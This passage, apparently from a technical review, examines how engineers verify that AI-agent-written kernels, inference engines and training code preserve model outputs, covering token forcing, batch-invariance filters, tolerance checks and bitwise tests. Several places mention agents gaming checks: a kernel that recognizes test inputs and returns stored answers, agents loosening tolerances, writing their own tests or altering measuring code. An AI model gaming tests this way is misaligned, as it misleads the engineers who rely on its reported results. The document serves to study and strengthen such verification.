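This is good evidence that token forcing can catch a fault that a significance test on accuracy misses. An equivalence test on accuracy might have done better than the significance test. With a margin of 2 points, it would have accepted the lossless 27-billion-parameter system and rejected the faulty one, but with a margin of 4 points it would have accepted both. The experiment tested only one kind of fault, a strong one, so it doesn't show how small a fault token forcing can detect. Because all the text came from greedy decoding, the method can't test whether a system's random sampling is correct.

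### Three standards behind one claim

Li and colleagues argue that SpecPilot's techniques are lossless by design, and they use token forcing to look for bugs and cheating. However, the techniques meet different standards of equivalence.

W12 is a format that stores each BF16 weight in 12 bits instead of 16. The weights that contribute to one output usually have similar sizes, so most of their exponents fall within a window of 16 consecutive powers of two. W12 stores each exponent's position in this window, which takes four bits instead of eight. For example, if the window runs from 2⁻¹⁸ to 2⁻³, a weight of about 0.01 (1.28 × 2⁻⁷) has position 11, counting from 0. About 7 weights in 100,000 fall outside their window, and W12 stores them exactly in a separate list.

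When the server loads a model, it decodes every tensor and compares it bit for bit with the original file. Because this check covers every weight in the new format, it establishes bitwise identity for the weights, but not for the outputs. W12 replaces cuBLAS with its own matrix kernel, which adds the products in its own fixed order, so the results can round differently. The check therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that W12 compresses models "without changing any output".

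A second technique speeds up the language-model head, the matrix product that turns the model's final vector h into logits. SpecPilot first computes approximate logits from an 8-bit copy of the weights. If w is a token's original row of weights and ŵ is the 8-bit version, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error:

|w · h − ŵ · h| ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ · ‖h‖

Suppose the approximate logits of three tokens are 20, 19.5 and 18, and each is within 0.4 of the true logit. The first token's true logit is at least 19.6 and the third's is at most 18.4, so the third token can't be the top one. The program discards it and recomputes the other two logits from the original weights. If too many tokens remain, it runs the full head instead. On an H100 GPU, this cut the time for the head from 878 to 482 microseconds.

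The bound guarantees only which token has the highest logit. The program never computes exact logits for the discarded tokens, so this shortcut can't provide exact probabilities for random sampling or training.

SpecPilot's new verification kernels change the rounding. The 27-billion-parameter target model has layers that update a running state after every token, so checking several alternative continuations requires the state along each one. A slower kernel follows each continuation step by step, while a faster one rewrites the chain of updates as matrix products. The researchers report that the faster kernel's outputs stay within one BF16 rounding step of the slower one's. Their case for equivalence combines an argument for equality in exact arithmetic with a numerical tolerance. The top token can still change when the leading tokens are nearly tied, which the definition of "lossless" allows.

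The fastest version also checks drafts with a low-precision copy of the target model, which picks the same top token as the exact weights at about 98% of positions. Accepting tokens based on the copy alone would introduce more mismatches than the rate rule allows, so SpecPilot uses the copy's choices only as a better draft and decides which tokens to accept with a pass over the exact weights. With these techniques, single requests ran up to 10.87 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 4.46 times for the stock engine in the same setting.

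### Checks on generated kernels

Bao and colleagues examined 131 published kernels that agents had written. Batch invariance was relevant to 83 of them, and 19 of those violated it. In one attention kernel, the number of pieces a request's cache was split into depended on the batch size. According to its code, a long text's cache is split into 64 pieces when the server processes the text alone and 9 when the text shares a batch with seven similar ones. The resulting difference in output can easily be small enough to pass a tolerance test.

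BIEvolve puts each new kernel through four stages:

1. A program reads the source code and rejects the kernel if the batch size can influence certain quantities, such as the number of pieces.
2. The agent system's usual test compares the kernel with the reference within a tolerance.
3. A second test runs one input alone and then in larger batches, and compares the results bit for bit.
4. The system measures the speed of the kernels that remain.

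The researchers added BIEvolve to three agent systems. Among final kernels that passed the tolerance test, the share with no confirmed violation of batch invariance rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup. About 8% of these kernels still violated batch invariance despite passing a filter designed to prevent this.

A separate test on 200 kernels, half of which had confirmed violations, suggests why. Reading the source code caught 83% of the violations, the bitwise comparison caught 55%, and the two together caught 92%. The full filter wrongly rejected 2% of the other kernels. Batch invariance is defined over every batch size, set of neighboring requests and position in the batch, but the bitwise comparison tests only a few batches and always puts the input first. It can therefore easily miss the batch size at which a kernel changes its method.

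Yoo and colleagues studied where in a calculation to apply a tolerance. They introduced 11 typical mistakes, one at a time, into an attention block and a feed-forward block of a transformer. An end-to-end check compared only the final output, using a fixed tolerance. A per-operator check compared every intermediate tensor, using tolerances based on the errors in 20 correct runs.

In BF16, no fixed tolerance worked well. For the attention block, a tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct run, while 0.01 missed two of the five mistakes. For the feed-forward block, 0.01 rejected every correct run, while 0.1 missed two of the six mistakes. The per-operator check rejected no correct runs. It detected four of the five attention mistakes and five of the six feed-forward mistakes, although it caught one of the attention mistakes in only 12 of 20 runs.

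The end-to-end check does worse because later operators can shrink an error before it reaches the output. For example, replacing the GELU function with an approximation that takes less compute produced a clear difference immediately afterward, but no tolerance on the final output could reliably distinguish the replacement from ordinary rounding. Under certain assumptions, the final error is guaranteed to be small if every operator's error is small, but an operator can be inaccurate even when the final error is small.

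Neither check caught a running total that used BF16 instead of FP32. In FP32, the two checks performed almost equally well. MKEvolve still uses KernelBench's tolerance for its main results, and Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of zeros can sometimes pass that tolerance. A per-operator check also needs access to the intermediate tensors. Agents often gain speed by fusing several operators into one kernel that never stores those tensors, so the most heavily optimized kernels may be the hardest to check this way.

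### AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's AI stack

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind that proposes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google has put several of the agent's changes into production. The white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the first three changes in the table, and a later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), mentions the fourth.

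| Change | Check in Google's account | What the account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix kernel that trains Gemini | None on the numbers. The kernel stays correct "by construction" because the rule doesn't alter the mathematical operation | Whether the outputs kept the same bits, and whether training was affected |
| Removal of unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | "Robust verification methods", and validation by TPU designers | Which methods, and whether they covered every input |
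| Faster compiler-generated code for attention, for use in inference | Comparison with the original code on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts for all possible inputs | The tolerance, how the experts confirmed the code, and what counted as correct |
| A "counterintuitive" circuit in the next generation of TPUs | None | Any check |

Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new tile sizes made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If the kernel works for every tile size, a new rule for choosing among them preserves equality in exact arithmetic by construction, though the bits may differ. Google may well have compared the kernel's outputs before using the rule in training, but the white paper doesn't describe such a comparison.

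The attention code has the best-documented check of the four. The check combines tests on random inputs with a claim about all inputs, and it applies to inference, where small rounding differences can't build up in the weights. For circuits, engineers can often prove that two designs give the same output bits for every input. Google's phrase "functional correctness" could describe either such a proof or a large set of tests.

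### Whether an inference check is enough for training

A check designed for inference can miss quantities that training depends on. Token forcing checks only which token is chosen at each position. Reinforcement learning also uses that token's probability, and all training uses gradients, which a test of generated text doesn't cover. A team would have to test SpecPilot's random sampling and reported probabilities before using it to generate training data. A mismatch that users would never notice can ruin a training run, as the collapse of the ordinary run in the VeXact experiments shows. BIEvolve's test is closer to what reinforcement learning requires, but two batch-invariant engines can still produce different results if they use different kernels.

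Fan and colleagues designed ATTUNE's check for training. Before a job starts, ATTUNE compares its settings with the original ones and looks up each difference in a registry that the agent can't edit. It blocks changes that the registry lists as altering what the model learns, and allows unknown changes but flags them for review. After the run, it compares the loss at the first step with the original loss. In the researchers' tests, legitimate changes moved this loss by less than 2%, while faults such as shifting the labels by one token moved it by more than 150%.

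The first-step loss comes from a forward pass with the starting weights, so comparing it can't reveal a fault in the gradients or the optimizer. For example, one setting that appears to affect only communication between GPUs also stops the trainer from accumulating gradients in FP32. The loss comparison would not detect this, so ATTUNE depends on someone having listed the setting in the registry. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle fault can pass. Longer comparisons can reject runs that should pass. When Fan and colleagues tried an existing test that compares loss curves, it rejected 151 of 702 pairs of runs with identical settings.

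In A-Train, Chen and colleagues train a complete model with each proposed trainer and compare the model's quality with that of a fixed reference. Because the reference never changes, small losses can't add up over a series of accepted changes. They avoid short comparisons because a new trainer can match the original for many updates and still miss the quality target later, or differ at the first update and reach the target sooner.

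Checking that a model reaches the same quality score suits a team that wants an equally good model in less time, but it doesn't test equivalence. In one search, the agent froze the bottom four layers of a 40-layer model, and in another it added a second term to the loss. Models trained with such changes can reach the same score and still behave differently in ways it doesn't measure, such as how often they admit to failure.

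### Accepting bit-identical changes automatically

Many engineers would, with good reason, be comfortable letting a system accept a change without review if the results stay bitwise identical. The test has no threshold that an agent or a hurried engineer could loosen. Small differences can't accumulate over many accepted changes, and if every training step matches, the final weights do too. Reviewers can then focus on changes that alter the rounding. W12's check on stored weights is close to ideal because it covers every value and runs each time the server loads a model.

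Most bitwise tests cover much less. SpecPilot's deliberately faulty systems behaved normally for the first 2,048 tokens, so a bitwise comparison of the development outputs could not have exposed the fault. An agent rewarded for speed may also find such gaps by itself. Its kernel could recognize a test input and return a stored answer, or contain a data race that happens not to affect the output during the test. MKEvolve uses a language model to look for cheating. A-Train uses one to review each change, and also checks whether the agent has altered the measuring code.

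Accepting a change automatically seems reasonable when the comparison covers every value the change can affect, or when a proof covers every input. A match on sample inputs is weaker evidence, and relying on it makes more sense where a mistake is easy to notice and undo. That is more often true of a server than of a long training run, where an error may have altered the weights before anyone notices it. Requiring identical bits for every change would rule out most optimizations that reorder arithmetic, including SpecPilot's verification kernels.

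### Choosing the standard and the reference

The right standard depends on how people will use the result, which can't be determined from the code alone. SpecPilot's certified head is adequate for a service that always uses greedy decoding, but not for one that samples at random or for a team that needs probabilities for training. The thresholds are also human choices, since the limits of 0.5 percentage points on extra mismatches and 5% on a change in loss don't follow from the mathematics.

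The agent should not control these choices. Yoo and colleagues compared MKEvolve with an earlier system, KernelFalcon, in which the language model writes its own tests and can change the tolerance. Some of KernelFalcon's kernels failed the stricter tolerance that the researchers used in their evaluation. In *LARK* (2026), the task fixes the theorem before the agent writes a kernel. The agent must prove that the kernel equals a given PyTorch module in exact arithmetic, has no data races and always finishes. The proof checker Lean then verifies the proof, so a mistake by the agent can make the proof fail but can't produce a certificate for a different theorem.

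Even then, someone has to decide whether the PyTorch module, or SpecPilot's stock engine, computes the right thing. Suppose the stock engine had a bug that changed 2% of its tokens, and an agent fixed it. The corrected engine would disagree with the stock engine at about 2% of positions, so the rate rule would reject it. An engineer would have to examine the disagreements to determine which engine was right.
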